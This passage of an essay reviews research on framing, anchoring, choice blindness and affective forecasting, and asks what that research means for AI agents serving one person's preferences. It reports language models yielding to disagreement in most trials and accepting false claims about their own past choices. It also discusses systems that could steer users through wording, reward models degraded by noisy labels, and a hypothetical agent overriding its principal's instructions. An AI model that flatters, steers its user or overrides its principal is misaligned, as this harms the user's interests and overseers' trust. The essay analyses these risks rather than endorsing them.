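The effect is real but smaller than it first seemed. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran the disease problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. It was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86 percent of the samples, and in the opposite direction in none. Kühberger translates 0.60 into a rise from 36 to 64 percent in the share of people making a given choice. The effect was 0.52 in a 2018 meta-analysis that Kühberger describes, after correcting for unpublished studies, and about 0.61 in a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries.

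Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, failed to replicate the effect after rewriting the problem as a decision about COVID restrictions and putting it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Most other replications from that year found effects at least as large as those of Klein and colleagues, and within the Gaines survey the gap was, if anything, larger among people who knew somebody who had died of COVID. The result therefore probably does not mean that people see through the wording once the problem is real to them. Gaines had also changed the gain wording to "200 of those 600 people", which makes the missing 400 easier to notice.

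The original problem describes the sure programme incompletely. Readers learn either that 200 people will be saved or that 400 will die, and must work out the rest. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found that they could enlarge, remove or reverse the effect by changing which half of the information they gave. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, who decided about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often they chose the risky option, with the descriptions put in terms of the 600 lives.

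| Description of the options | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original problem | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options in full ("200 saved and 400 not saved") | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| "200 saved" against "2/3 chance none saved"; "400 die" against "1/3 chance none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% |

Most choices went to the sure option under both original wordings, so the famous majority reversal did not recur. Complete descriptions cut the gap between the wordings from 24 points to 10. But with the most one-sided descriptions, the share choosing the risky option ranged from about one in nine to more than four in five, though the outcomes were the same. Prospect theory does not predict this pattern because, as DeKay points out, it does not specify how people should handle a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved", or what they should infer when half the information is missing.

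### When the same person sees both wordings

All of these experiments gave the two wordings to different people. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave both versions of the disease problem to the same 292 Princeton students, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. Of these students, 72 percent made the same choice both times. Three-quarters of the rest switched in the direction expected from the wording.

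The students' first answers are less reassuring for anyone who wants to act on a person's wishes. Of those who saw the gain wording first, 25 percent chose the risky programme, compared with 57 percent of those who saw the loss wording first. If everyone had answered each version afresh, at least 32 percent would have changed in the predicted direction, but only 21 percent did (three-quarters of the 28 percent who were inconsistent). Some students had evidently recognised the problem and stuck to their earlier answer, which the first wording had already influenced.

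Thinking harder also had limited benefit. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking were more consistent than the rest (79 percent versus 65 percent), but the wording influenced their first answers just as much. People who answer consistently may therefore only be remembering their previous answer. In a separate experiment with 365 students, LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half of them to explain their choices, but this did not reduce the effect of the wording either.

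Presenting the other side before people decide seems to help more. The political scientist James Druckman (2004) gave some participants the opposite wording as well, and had others discuss the problem in groups whose members had read different versions. Both conditions greatly reduced framing effects and often eliminated them. Changing the order in which people consider their reasons also helps. According to *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025), this reduced the effect of a frame from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. So reordering reasons can remove more than half of the effect without any new facts, though a good part remains.

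### Three defences of framed choices

Several writers think that the people in these experiments only seem irrational, and that experimenters have misread what a change of wording does.

The psychologist David Mandel (2014) argues that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die, just as someone who says she has two coats to give away may well have a third. On this reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, and people who switch are responding to different facts. This would explain why the gap is smaller when the descriptions are complete, since "200 saved and 400 not saved" covers everyone, but it does not explain the 10 points that remain. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) tested the idea more directly by adding "exactly" to the numbers, and still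 found the framing effect.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) argue more broadly that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent wordings carries information. In one experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, and the experimenter then asked for one of the cups. People were more likely to hand over the cup that had been full when asked for the "half-empty" one. Listeners who know that speakers talk this way can reasonably draw conclusions from the wording. This explanation fits simple descriptions well, such as calling beef 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat, where the label suggests how the beef compares with other beef. It might also explain the remaining 10 points, because complete descriptions still refer to saving or dying. But the disease problem presents its figures as exact scientific estimates, so the wording can suggest few additional facts.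 It could still suggest a recommendation, with "saved" serving as praise for the sure programme. If so, people are being reasonable, and their answers partly reflect what they think the questioner's opinion is.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2020) argues that people can reasonably value an act differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both fit it. Kühberger recounts his example of Agamemnon, the Greek king who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon can see the killing as obedience to the goddess Artemis or as the murder of his child. Each description brings out real reasons that the other hides, and ignoring either would not improve his thinking. Kühberger replies that this is much harder to say of a project with a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of failure. The disease problem seems closer to the project, because preventing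 a death and saving a life are the same reason in different words. When Tversky gave the problem to public-health officials and showed them that their answers had followed the wording, they responded, as Gaines quotes Kahneman, with "embarrassed silence". If they had had good reasons for answering differently, they would presumably have mentioned them.

These defences do little to support a single-principal target, because a person can be entirely rational and still give an answer that depends on how the system asked. If Mandel is right, more careful wording would remove some of the instability. If Sher and McKenzie are right, a person's answer combines her own wishes with her guess about the adviser's. If Bermúdez is right about a hard decision, the person has two considered views of it and may have no single ranking for a system to find.

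### An agent that writes the options

Suppose Dana's AI agent finds that $15,000 of her savings is in a failing investment. It can sell now and recover $5,000, or wait, with a one in three chance of recovering all $15,000 and a two in three chance of losing it all. The agent has to describe these options to Dana, who hasn't asked for any particular wording. She is more likely to sell if it writes that selling "keeps $5,000" than if it writes that selling "loses $10,000", though both are true.

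Early evidence suggests that the effect carries over to conversations with chatbots. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 548 people faced such problems while talking to a chatbot. The wording of a risky choice affected their decisions strongly when the conversation was complex but only weakly when it was simple. An agent that handles somebody's finances and medical paperwork will presumably have complex conversations more often.

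The wording of the options partly determines Dana's answer, and the system that is supposed to follow her answer also chooses the wording. It can influence her without intending to, and training that rewards a system for influencing its user would make the problem worse. If the system habitually describes options in terms of losses, Dana will take somewhat more risk in every decision it brings her. Because these errors all go in the same direction, they won't cancel out as random mistakes would, and the record of her answers will make her look like someone who likes taking risks.

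The agent could give Dana complete descriptions, which DeKay's results suggest would remove over half of the gap. It could also show her both wordings before she answers, which Druckman's results support. But even a combined description may not be neutral. In the Gaines survey, people who read about both lives saved and deaths chose the sure option more often than people who read either version alone. For the sale of a house, Dana may be willing to read the options twice and say what she would give up for certainty. She is unlikely to do that for the hundreds of smaller decisions she hired the agent to handle, so the agent's wording will keep affecting what she appears to want in those decisions.

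## Prices and reasons made up when the question is asked

The two wordings of the disease problem at least described the programmes, but a number that has nothing to do with the options can also influence an answer. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman showed it in 1974 by having people spin a wheel of fortune and then estimate the share of African countries in the United Nations. Those who got a higher number gave higher estimates. They were guessing at a fact they didn't know. What someone would pay for a bottle of wine ought to be less open to anchoring, since it depends on her own tastes.

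### A price from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this on 55 business students at MIT, using six products with an average shop price of about $70. Students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, so someone whose number ended in 25 was asked about $25. They then wrote down the most they would pay. Either the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum could lead to a real purchase, under a rule that made it in the students' interest to state their true maximum. The table shows the average prices they named.

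| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the individual figures are rough. But the correlation between number and price was statistically significant for all six products, ranging from 0.32 to 0.52.

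The students' answers were still orderly. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above the trackball, and both groups in the table valued the rare wine about 35 percent more than the average one. They seemed to know how the wines compared but not what either was worth in dollars. Ariely and his colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that the first answer is arbitrary and later answers are consistent with it.

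They explain it by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. A student might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so her tastes don't determine whether she buys either one. If she happens to accept the average wine at $25, she will accept the rare one too, and any prices she names afterwards have to be above $25, with the higher price for the rare wine.

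Because the students might have known too little about the products, the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which people could sample in full before pricing it. After 132 people heard it, one group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, a second group considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third considered no price. They all then named the lowest payment they would accept to listen to noises of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40, and the third group for 44. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

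The first payment people considered could influence their asking price more than the most recent one. In an experiment with three different noises, 44 people considered a payment for listening to each noise. Some considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others considered the same payments in reverse. For the third noise, people who had started with 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started with 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63.

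Auctions had brought gamblers' bids into line with their choices, but they did not produce a common price for the noises. Ariely and colleagues auctioned the noises in groups of six to eight people, starting some groups from 10 cents and others from a dollar. Bids within each group moved closer together, apparently because bidders were settling on a local price. The two sets of groups stayed apart, averaging 67 cents and $2.11 for a minute of noise.

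This weakens repeated choices as evidence for stable preferences. Most of the Warwick participants who reversed had chosen the safer bet eight times out of eight, which chance error could hardly explain. But someone who made an arbitrary first choice, remembered it and stuck to it would also choose the same bet eight times.

### What remains after the replications

Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) gave random numbers from a computer to students recruited for a laboratory. The numbers made no detectable difference to what 78 students said they would pay for six products. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth would pay $30.70 for a keyboard, and those with numbers in the highest fifth would pay $28.31. The study found only weak effects on selling prices and none on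 prices for lotteries.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated a noise experiment with 116 people. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports an anchoring effect of about 0.22 standard deviations in the repeat, compared with an average of 1.3 in four of the original results.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the number and the price. The correlation was 0.21 when the number was explicitly random and 0.42 when it had some relevance to the product. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in prices associated with the number, which is about 4 percent for random numbers, compared with 27 percent for the keyboard in the original experiment.

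Even the 4 percent may come from people who took the number as a hint. In Amsterdam, Ioannidis and colleagues had 316 people roll a die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, so that nobody could doubt it was random. People with numbers above the median then asked €6.07 for a bottle of wine and those below it €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also compared 19 studies that used real payments and found an effect only where participants could have thought the number was informative. Some people may think this of a social security number, as about a third of the participants in one earlier experiment did.

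Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) disagree in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. They found clear anchoring effects in experiments with 392 students, and could not explain the conflicting results by differences in procedure, including how the number was generated. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the instructions in those experiments did not rule out a link between the number and the product's price. The objection is fair, but their own evidence on plainly random numbers comes from only two research teams. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review covering judgements of every kind, finds a large average effect that shrinks or vanishes when the numbers are random.

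An obviously meaningless number probably changes the prices people name only a little, much less than a number that looks relevant does. The numbers an AI agent mentions will usually look relevant. If it asks Dana whether she would pay $200 extra for a direct flight, she can reasonably take $200 as a clue to what such flights cost. If she then names $180 as her limit, her answer may reflect the agent's suggestion.

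That limit could also last. In Yoon and Fong (2019), *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, students considered a random price once and named their own prices on later occasions. The random price's effect on their answers weakened but lasted at least eight weeks. In another experiment, people who had considered a low or middling number gave steadier prices a week apart than people who had considered none. The effect of high numbers wore off within the week. An arbitrary question can therefore produce a fairly stable price, and an agent that checked Dana's answer by asking again next month would find it confirmed.

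### Reasons for choices people never made

People are often wrong about their own reasons, which complicates Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion to look for stability in the reasons and values behind people's preferences. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When explaining their choice, none of them mentioned position, and they cited supposed differences between the stockings.

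Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*. When experimenters altered people's answers about moral and political issues, people caught between 33 and 50 percent of the changes, and some argued for the opposite of what they had said. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports these figures and also cites evidence that swapped faces influenced people's later choices and that reversed political answers shifted their voting intentions.

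Wu's first experiment applied the method to the kind of work that trains chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For about half the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed only one answer. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer shown in its place wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

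The 91 percent figure doesn't show how often workers were fooled. In 42 cases (21 percent), the justification drew on the swapped answer. In 69 it matched the answer the worker had really chosen, so they may have remembered their choice, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Wu also counted workers who criticised the displayed answer without mentioning a swap as not having noticed. Wu argues that this matters little for training, because someone who notices and keeps quiet leaves the same wrong record as someone who doesn't notice. But nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work. The experiment suggests that workers hold these judgements loosely. It doesn't measure how many of their recorded picks are wrong, which would require giving the same people the same pairs again.

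In the second experiment, Wu calmly and falsely told 15 language models, all of them now old, that they had picked the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. The models could still read their earlier answers, so catching the error was mainly a matter of looking back. When Wu had them state their first choice without giving reasons, acceptance rose in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six others still caught almost every error. Disagreement changed the models' answers far more often than false information did. When Wu reported a model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time.

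The third experiment tested how wrong labels affect the reward models used in RLHF. Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 comparisons, after randomly swapping the winner and loser in up to half of them. The gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong for one model and 33 percent for the other. Yet agreement with human raters about which answer is better, the standard check, fell by less than one percentage point when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were.

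Random errors can shrink the estimated utility gap between two options without changing their order. Suppose option A has a utility 1 higher than B, so that people pick A 73 percent of the time. If somebody swaps 24 percent of the labels at random, A wins 0.76 × 0.73 + 0.24 × 0.27 = 62 percent of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.49. A still ranks above B, so a test that checks only the order would not detect the errors.

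Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, as expected from training on noise. But the winning scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 meaningless scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the method was working.

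Random swaps are also a relatively mild error. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs hardest to tell apart, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, whereas swapping the easiest 30 percent did much less harm. People's picks are presumably also least stable on close calls, although Wu's direct evidence for this comes from the language models. These findings don't establish that real training data contain that many unstable labels.

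### Constructed or settled preferences

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) concluded from findings such as the casino reversals that people often form their preferences while being asked about them, so the answer depends on the task and the context. The rival view is that people have settled preferences, at least for things they know, but report them badly when a question is strange or unimportant. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a defender of standard economics would say that anyone with enough experience has relatively fixed preferences for common goods. Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is a version of this view.

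The two views make roughly these predictions:

| | Constructed preferences | Settled preferences, badly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | Answers settle near the first one, wherever it fell | Answers approach the same value from any starting point |
| Familiar choices | Earlier decisions limit what a new question can change | People know what they like and report it well |
| Important choices | More thought may produce a better answer, but there is no earlier ranking to find | More thought and higher stakes remove errors |

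The noise experiments with repeated choices favour the view that people make up prices when asked, since the groups never converged. But the replication by Maniadis and his colleagues makes the original gap look exaggerated, and the effect of the high numbers wore off within a week, which fits the settled view better. After the Amsterdam participants traded the wine with one another, their asking prices moved toward their trading group's average. They may have been conforming, or learning something about what the wine cost in shops.

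Familiarity is a poor way to test between the two views, because both predict that people's answers about familiar things will be steadier. The evidence seems to fit that prediction. Among studies that used numbers people might have thought informative, Ioannidis and colleagues found stronger effects for unfamiliar goods. People also notice far more changes to their political answers than to their choices of faces, though the methods differ too much for a strict comparison. At the other extreme, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had sampled it.

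The evidence on whether higher stakes weaken anchoring is thin. Ariely and his colleagues raised the payments tenfold in one noise experiment, and people with high social security numbers still asked for more than people with low ones ($5.76 against $3.55). Li and colleagues found smaller effects in studies where everyone's answers counted for money, but the difference largely disappeared once they controlled for other features of the studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* does associate incentives with weaker effects. But the stakes in these experiments were mostly a few dollars or an ordinary household purchase, while a choice such as where to retire is important and unfamiliar. On the settled view, people should take more care over such a choice, whereas on the constructed view they should have less to go on.

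Each view fits only some preferences. People seem to have firm rankings of many familiar things and firm opinions on some public questions, but they work out exact trade-offs when asked. In the tenfold experiment, the social security number changed what people charged for the noise but not where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus. Still, choosing is not a safer method than pricing in general, because Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay*, report that context can affect choices more than it affects prices.

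An agent acting for one person needs to know many such trade-offs. Dana may be certain that she would rather live near her sister than near the sea, but have no idea how much smaller a house she would accept to be near her sister until the agent asks her.

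## Academics who misjudged how a tenure decision would feel

Some preferences are much more stable than how much someone would pay for a bottle of wine. An assistant professor at an American university may work for years towards tenure, a permanent post, and is unlikely to stop wanting it because somebody rewords a question. But people pursue such goals partly because they expect success to make them happier, and they can be wrong about that. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*.

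Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, compared what academics expected to feel after a tenure decision with what others felt after one. They wrote to assistant professors in the College of Liberal Arts at the University of Texas at Austin, and to people whom the college had considered for tenure between 1984 and 1994. Replies came from 33 current assistant professors, 47 people who had won tenure and 20 who had not. The assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in general at various times after each outcome, from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). The others reported how happy they were at the time of the survey. These were the averages:

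| Time since the decision | Predicted with tenure | Predicted without tenure | Reported with tenure | Reported without tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 5.90 | 3.42 | 5.24 (25 people) | 4.71 (7 people) |
| Years six to ten | 5.65 | 4.97 | 5.82 (22 people) | 5.23 (13 people) |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the people who had been through it differed by only about 0.5. For the later years, the predicted and reported differences were close (0.7 and 0.6). The assistant professors knew which outcome they would like better and that the feeling would fade, but they expected it to last much longer than it apparently does.

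One cell of the table has only seven people, so the true difference in the first five years could easily be a point or more. The study also compared one group's predictions with a different group's reported results. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that those who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, in which case those who failed would tend to be people who cared less. And 11 of the 31 people without tenure never replied, and they may have been the unhappiest.

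A smaller study in the same article avoids comparing different people. The researchers questioned voters as they left a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them again a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had predicted their happiness would be 4.07 after a defeat. It was 5.33, slightly higher than before the election.

### Why people expect bad news to hurt for so long

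People who imagine an event tend to think about it and little else, which psychologists call *focalism*. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine their team winning an important game and forget the work deadlines that will also be on their minds that week. Similarly, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), someone who imagines a blind person's life pictures *becoming* blind instead of *being* blind.

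People also overlook how quickly they make sense of bad news. They find excuses, blame the judges, or decide they never much wanted the prize. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system, and the failure to foresee them *immune neglect*. The Richards voters had expected their opinion of Bush to stay the same if he won. A month after the election, they rated how good a governor he would be at 3.60 on a seven-point scale, up from 2.93, although he had not yet taken office.

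Laboratory experiments tested this explanation more directly. In one, students received an unflattering description of their personality from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer's description is easier to dismiss, and people who received one felt less bad than those who heard from the clinicians. People who only predicted their reaction expected to feel equally bad either way.

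Focalism should make people exaggerate the effects of both good and bad events, whereas immune neglect should apply only to bad ones. Across the tenure study, the election study and a study of students' romantic relationships, the error was much larger for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for good ones). This fits immune neglect, though Gilbert and colleagues point out that people may have seen the bad events as bigger than the good ones.

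### A dispute about the question

The assistant professors were asked a question that mentioned the tenure decision, unlike the people who had already been through one. In *Accuracy and artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that this explains part of the error, because people asked how they will feel in general after an event may think the question is about how they will feel about the event itself, which they can predict quite well.

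Suppose an assistant professor predicts that his happiness will be a 3 if he is denied tenure. He may be right about how he will feel whenever he thinks about the denial. But if he thinks about it for one of his 16 waking hours and feels like a 5 for the rest, his average for the day is (15 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 16, or about 4.9. His forecast would then be accurate for that one hour but too low for the day as a whole.

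Gilbert and colleagues considered a version of this objection in 1998. They answered that someone who fails to realise how rarely he will think about the event is making a real mistake, called focalism. That answer works only if he understood the question. Their laboratory experiments help somewhat, because people felt less bad than they had predicted even minutes after the bad news, when it was presumably still on their minds.

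In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that Levine and her colleagues had left contrary studies out of their meta-analysis, miscoded others, and merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine's group responded that the pattern stayed the same after they made the exclusions and corrections their critics wanted.

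The two sides mainly disagree about the strength of the feeling, so they are closer than this exchange suggests. A Grantome summary of a later research grant to Lench and Levine reports preliminary findings that people overestimate how often and how long they will have a feeling, but predict its strength far more accurately. If so, the assistant professor is roughly right about how much the letter will hurt but wrong about how much of the next five years it will spoil, and the second prediction matters more for deciding how to spend those years.

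Nobody seems to have repeated the tenure study on a large scale. The closest study asked about life as a whole. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data on 2,390 American adults who predicted how they would rate their lives in ten years and then rated them about nine years later. About 41 percent had been too optimistic, 27 percent too pessimistic and 32 percent about right. People under 60 tended to expect too much, and older people too little. The study didn't test whether people exaggerate the effect of a single event, but most of the forecasts were wrong even though the questions named no event to misjudge.

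### Preferring a choice that satisfies less

People who overlook their ability to make peace with an outcome may also choose conditions that make that harder. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs and had each student keep one print and give up another. Only some could swap the prints during the next few days. Students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than students who could. Only one student asked to swap. Other students had predicted that being able to swap would not affect how much they liked their print.

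Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in a second experiment Gilbert and Ebert told people whether the choice was final only after they had made it. Participants ranked nine art posters and took home either their third or fourth favourite. Those who then learned that the choice was final ranked their poster 0.71 places higher on average within 15 minutes. Those who learned they could exchange it within a month showed no such rise. When the researchers described both arrangements to another 89 students, 66 percent preferred the one that allowed an exchange.

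The key comparison involved only 29 people and barely reached statistical significance, so the effect may well be smaller than it looks. Gilbert and Ebert grant that being able to change one's mind is valuable when a choice might prove a terrible mistake, and that people may enjoy the freedom for its own sake. Still, most of the 89 students wanted an arrangement that seems to have left other people less satisfied.

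### Expecting to stay the same

People can also misjudge how a future event will feel because they will have changed by the time it happens. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them women who had visited the website of a French television programme. Some recalled how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds looking ahead with 40-year-olds looking back on the same decade of life. People predicted less change in their personalities, values and favourite things than people ten years older recalled.

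This seemed to affect what people would spend. In a separate study of 170 people, those asked about their current favourite band would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years' time, while those asked about their favourite band of ten years ago would pay $80 to see it that week. Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the second group knew what had become of the band since, including any bad albums.

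Jarrett's main objection is that people may remember more change than occurred, in which case their predictions could be correct. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to check this with data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of similarity where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. People's current and recalled personalities scored 0.51, and their current and predicted personalities scored 0.65. These results suggest that people remember past change accurately but underestimate future change. However, chance errors make two tests differ even when a person has stayed the same, so the real change was probably smaller than 0.52 implies, and people may have exaggerated it in memory.

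The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raises a further objection, which Berreby reports. Suppose a woman thinks that each of five favourites, such as her favourite food and her favourite music, has a 30 percent chance of changing. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes. Yet she should expect 1.5 changes on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and the gap between reported past change and predicted future change remained.

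A better test follows the same people over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 young adults for a year and 203 for four months. Measured change exceeded predicted change by 0.72 standard deviations and recalled change by 0.51, which suggests that people remember changing less than they did. Chance errors inflate these figures too, because an error in either direction counts as change. The direction of the predictions is more reliable evidence, because chance errors tend to cancel out in an average. People expected to improve more than they did. On most measures, about half got worse by their own ratings, and few had expected to.

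Results from larger studies are mixed. *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, published in 2026, asked 887 American adults how much personality changes over a lifetime. Silicon Canals reports that they underestimated the change found in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, though they were asked about people in general rather than themselves. In Harris and Busseri's data on life satisfaction, only 36 percent expected too little change. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they recalled, but Chinese participants did not. Many people in Western countries probably expect to change too little, by an uncertain amount. They will be too willing to make commitments that their future selves may not want. Experiences such as parenthood may be impossible to forecast at all, which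 adds to the problem.

### A steady wish that rests on a false forecast

An assistant professor's wish for tenure could pass every stability test in the earlier cases. He could want tenure for years, under every wording and elicitation method, and still be wrong about how getting it would feel. Asking him again would only confirm the wish. Asking more people would not help either, because they tend to make the same mistake, and the forecast of 3.42 was already an average of 33 people's answers. An alignment target based on what a whole population wants would therefore have the same error as one based on a single principal.

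Suppose Victor, an assistant professor, tells his AI agent to put tenure before everything else. The agent follows this instruction and cancels his summer with his children and spends his savings on a research assistant. If Victor judged these sacrifices worthwhile because he expected to be 2.5 points happier with tenure, and the true difference is 0.5, he will get about a fifth of the happiness he expected in return.

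People can make the same mistake about money. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues argue in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* that losses hurt less than people expect, because people find ways to explain them away. A bet with an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 is worth $2.50 on average, but someone who expects a lost dollar to hurt 2.25 times as much as a gained dollar pleases will turn it down. An agent that learned from such refusals would keep her savings out of reasonable investments to spare her pain she mostly wouldn't feel.

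An agent that acted on Victor's predicted feelings would book the summer holiday against his instructions, and he might well be happier for it. But its designers would first have to decide whether to consider his feelings about tenure or his general mood, and whether to look at next month or ten years ahead. They would also need to predict his feelings more accurately than he does.

A more serious problem is that people get used to things they had good reason to prevent, and the better they adapt, the less reason an agent that cares only about their mood has to prevent those things. The Richards voters were in their usual mood a month after losing, so such an agent would have seen little point in helping them vote. Gilbert and Ebert's results would even give it a reason to buy Victor's furniture from shops that refuse returns.

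A false forecast of happiness undermines a wish only to the extent that the wish depended on it, and many people would say they want things other than feeling good. Victor may want tenure so that he can work on unpopular questions without fear of losing his job, and the Richards voters presumably wanted a better governor more than a better mood. But people are poor judges of their own reasons, as the shoppers who praised identical stockings were, so they may not know how much of a wish rests on the happiness they expect from it.

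Victor's agent could tell him what people in his position later reported, and ask whether he still wants to give up the summer. If he does, his wish probably rests on something other than a prediction of how he would feel, so forecasting errors give the agent no reason to overrule him. If he hesitates, the agent has learned of his doubts before spending his savings. He could also reasonably have some doubt about the evidence, since the figure for life without tenure in the first five years comes from seven other people.

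## Deciding to become a parent, and other choices that change the chooser

Victor could check his forecast about tenure against reports from people who had already been through a tenure decision. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that someone deciding whether to have a first child can't correct her forecast this way, because nothing in her life so far resembles being a parent. The experience may also change what she wants.

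Many people make this decision by imagining life with a child and life without one, and choosing the life that seems better. Paul's argument against doing so has five steps:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each possible outcome. She weights these values by how likely the outcomes are and picks the option with the highest total.
2. The outcome that matters most here is what being a parent would be like for her.
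3. She cannot know what that is like until she is a parent.
4. She therefore has no rational basis for giving it any value, even a rough one.
5. So she cannot rationally choose to have a child, or choose not to, on the basis of what she thinks it would be like.

The third step relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul thinks that a childless person is in Mary's position, and that babysitting or having nieces and nephews does not change that.

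Some decision rules don't require probabilities. A cautious diner, for example, can pick the dish whose worst outcome is least bad. But she still has to know how bad each outcome would be. Paul illustrates this with a visitor to Australia choosing between marmalade and Vegemite, a salty yeast spread she has never tasted. The visitor knows that Vegemite may be delicious or disgusting, but not how delicious or how disgusting, so she can't apply the rule.

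Paul objects only to the usual reason for having children and doesn't claim that having them is a mistake. People can have children for other reasons, and in the past many wanted an heir or more help on the farm. But she adds that the experience of parenthood could be good or bad enough to outweigh all these other reasons.

### New knowledge and new preferences

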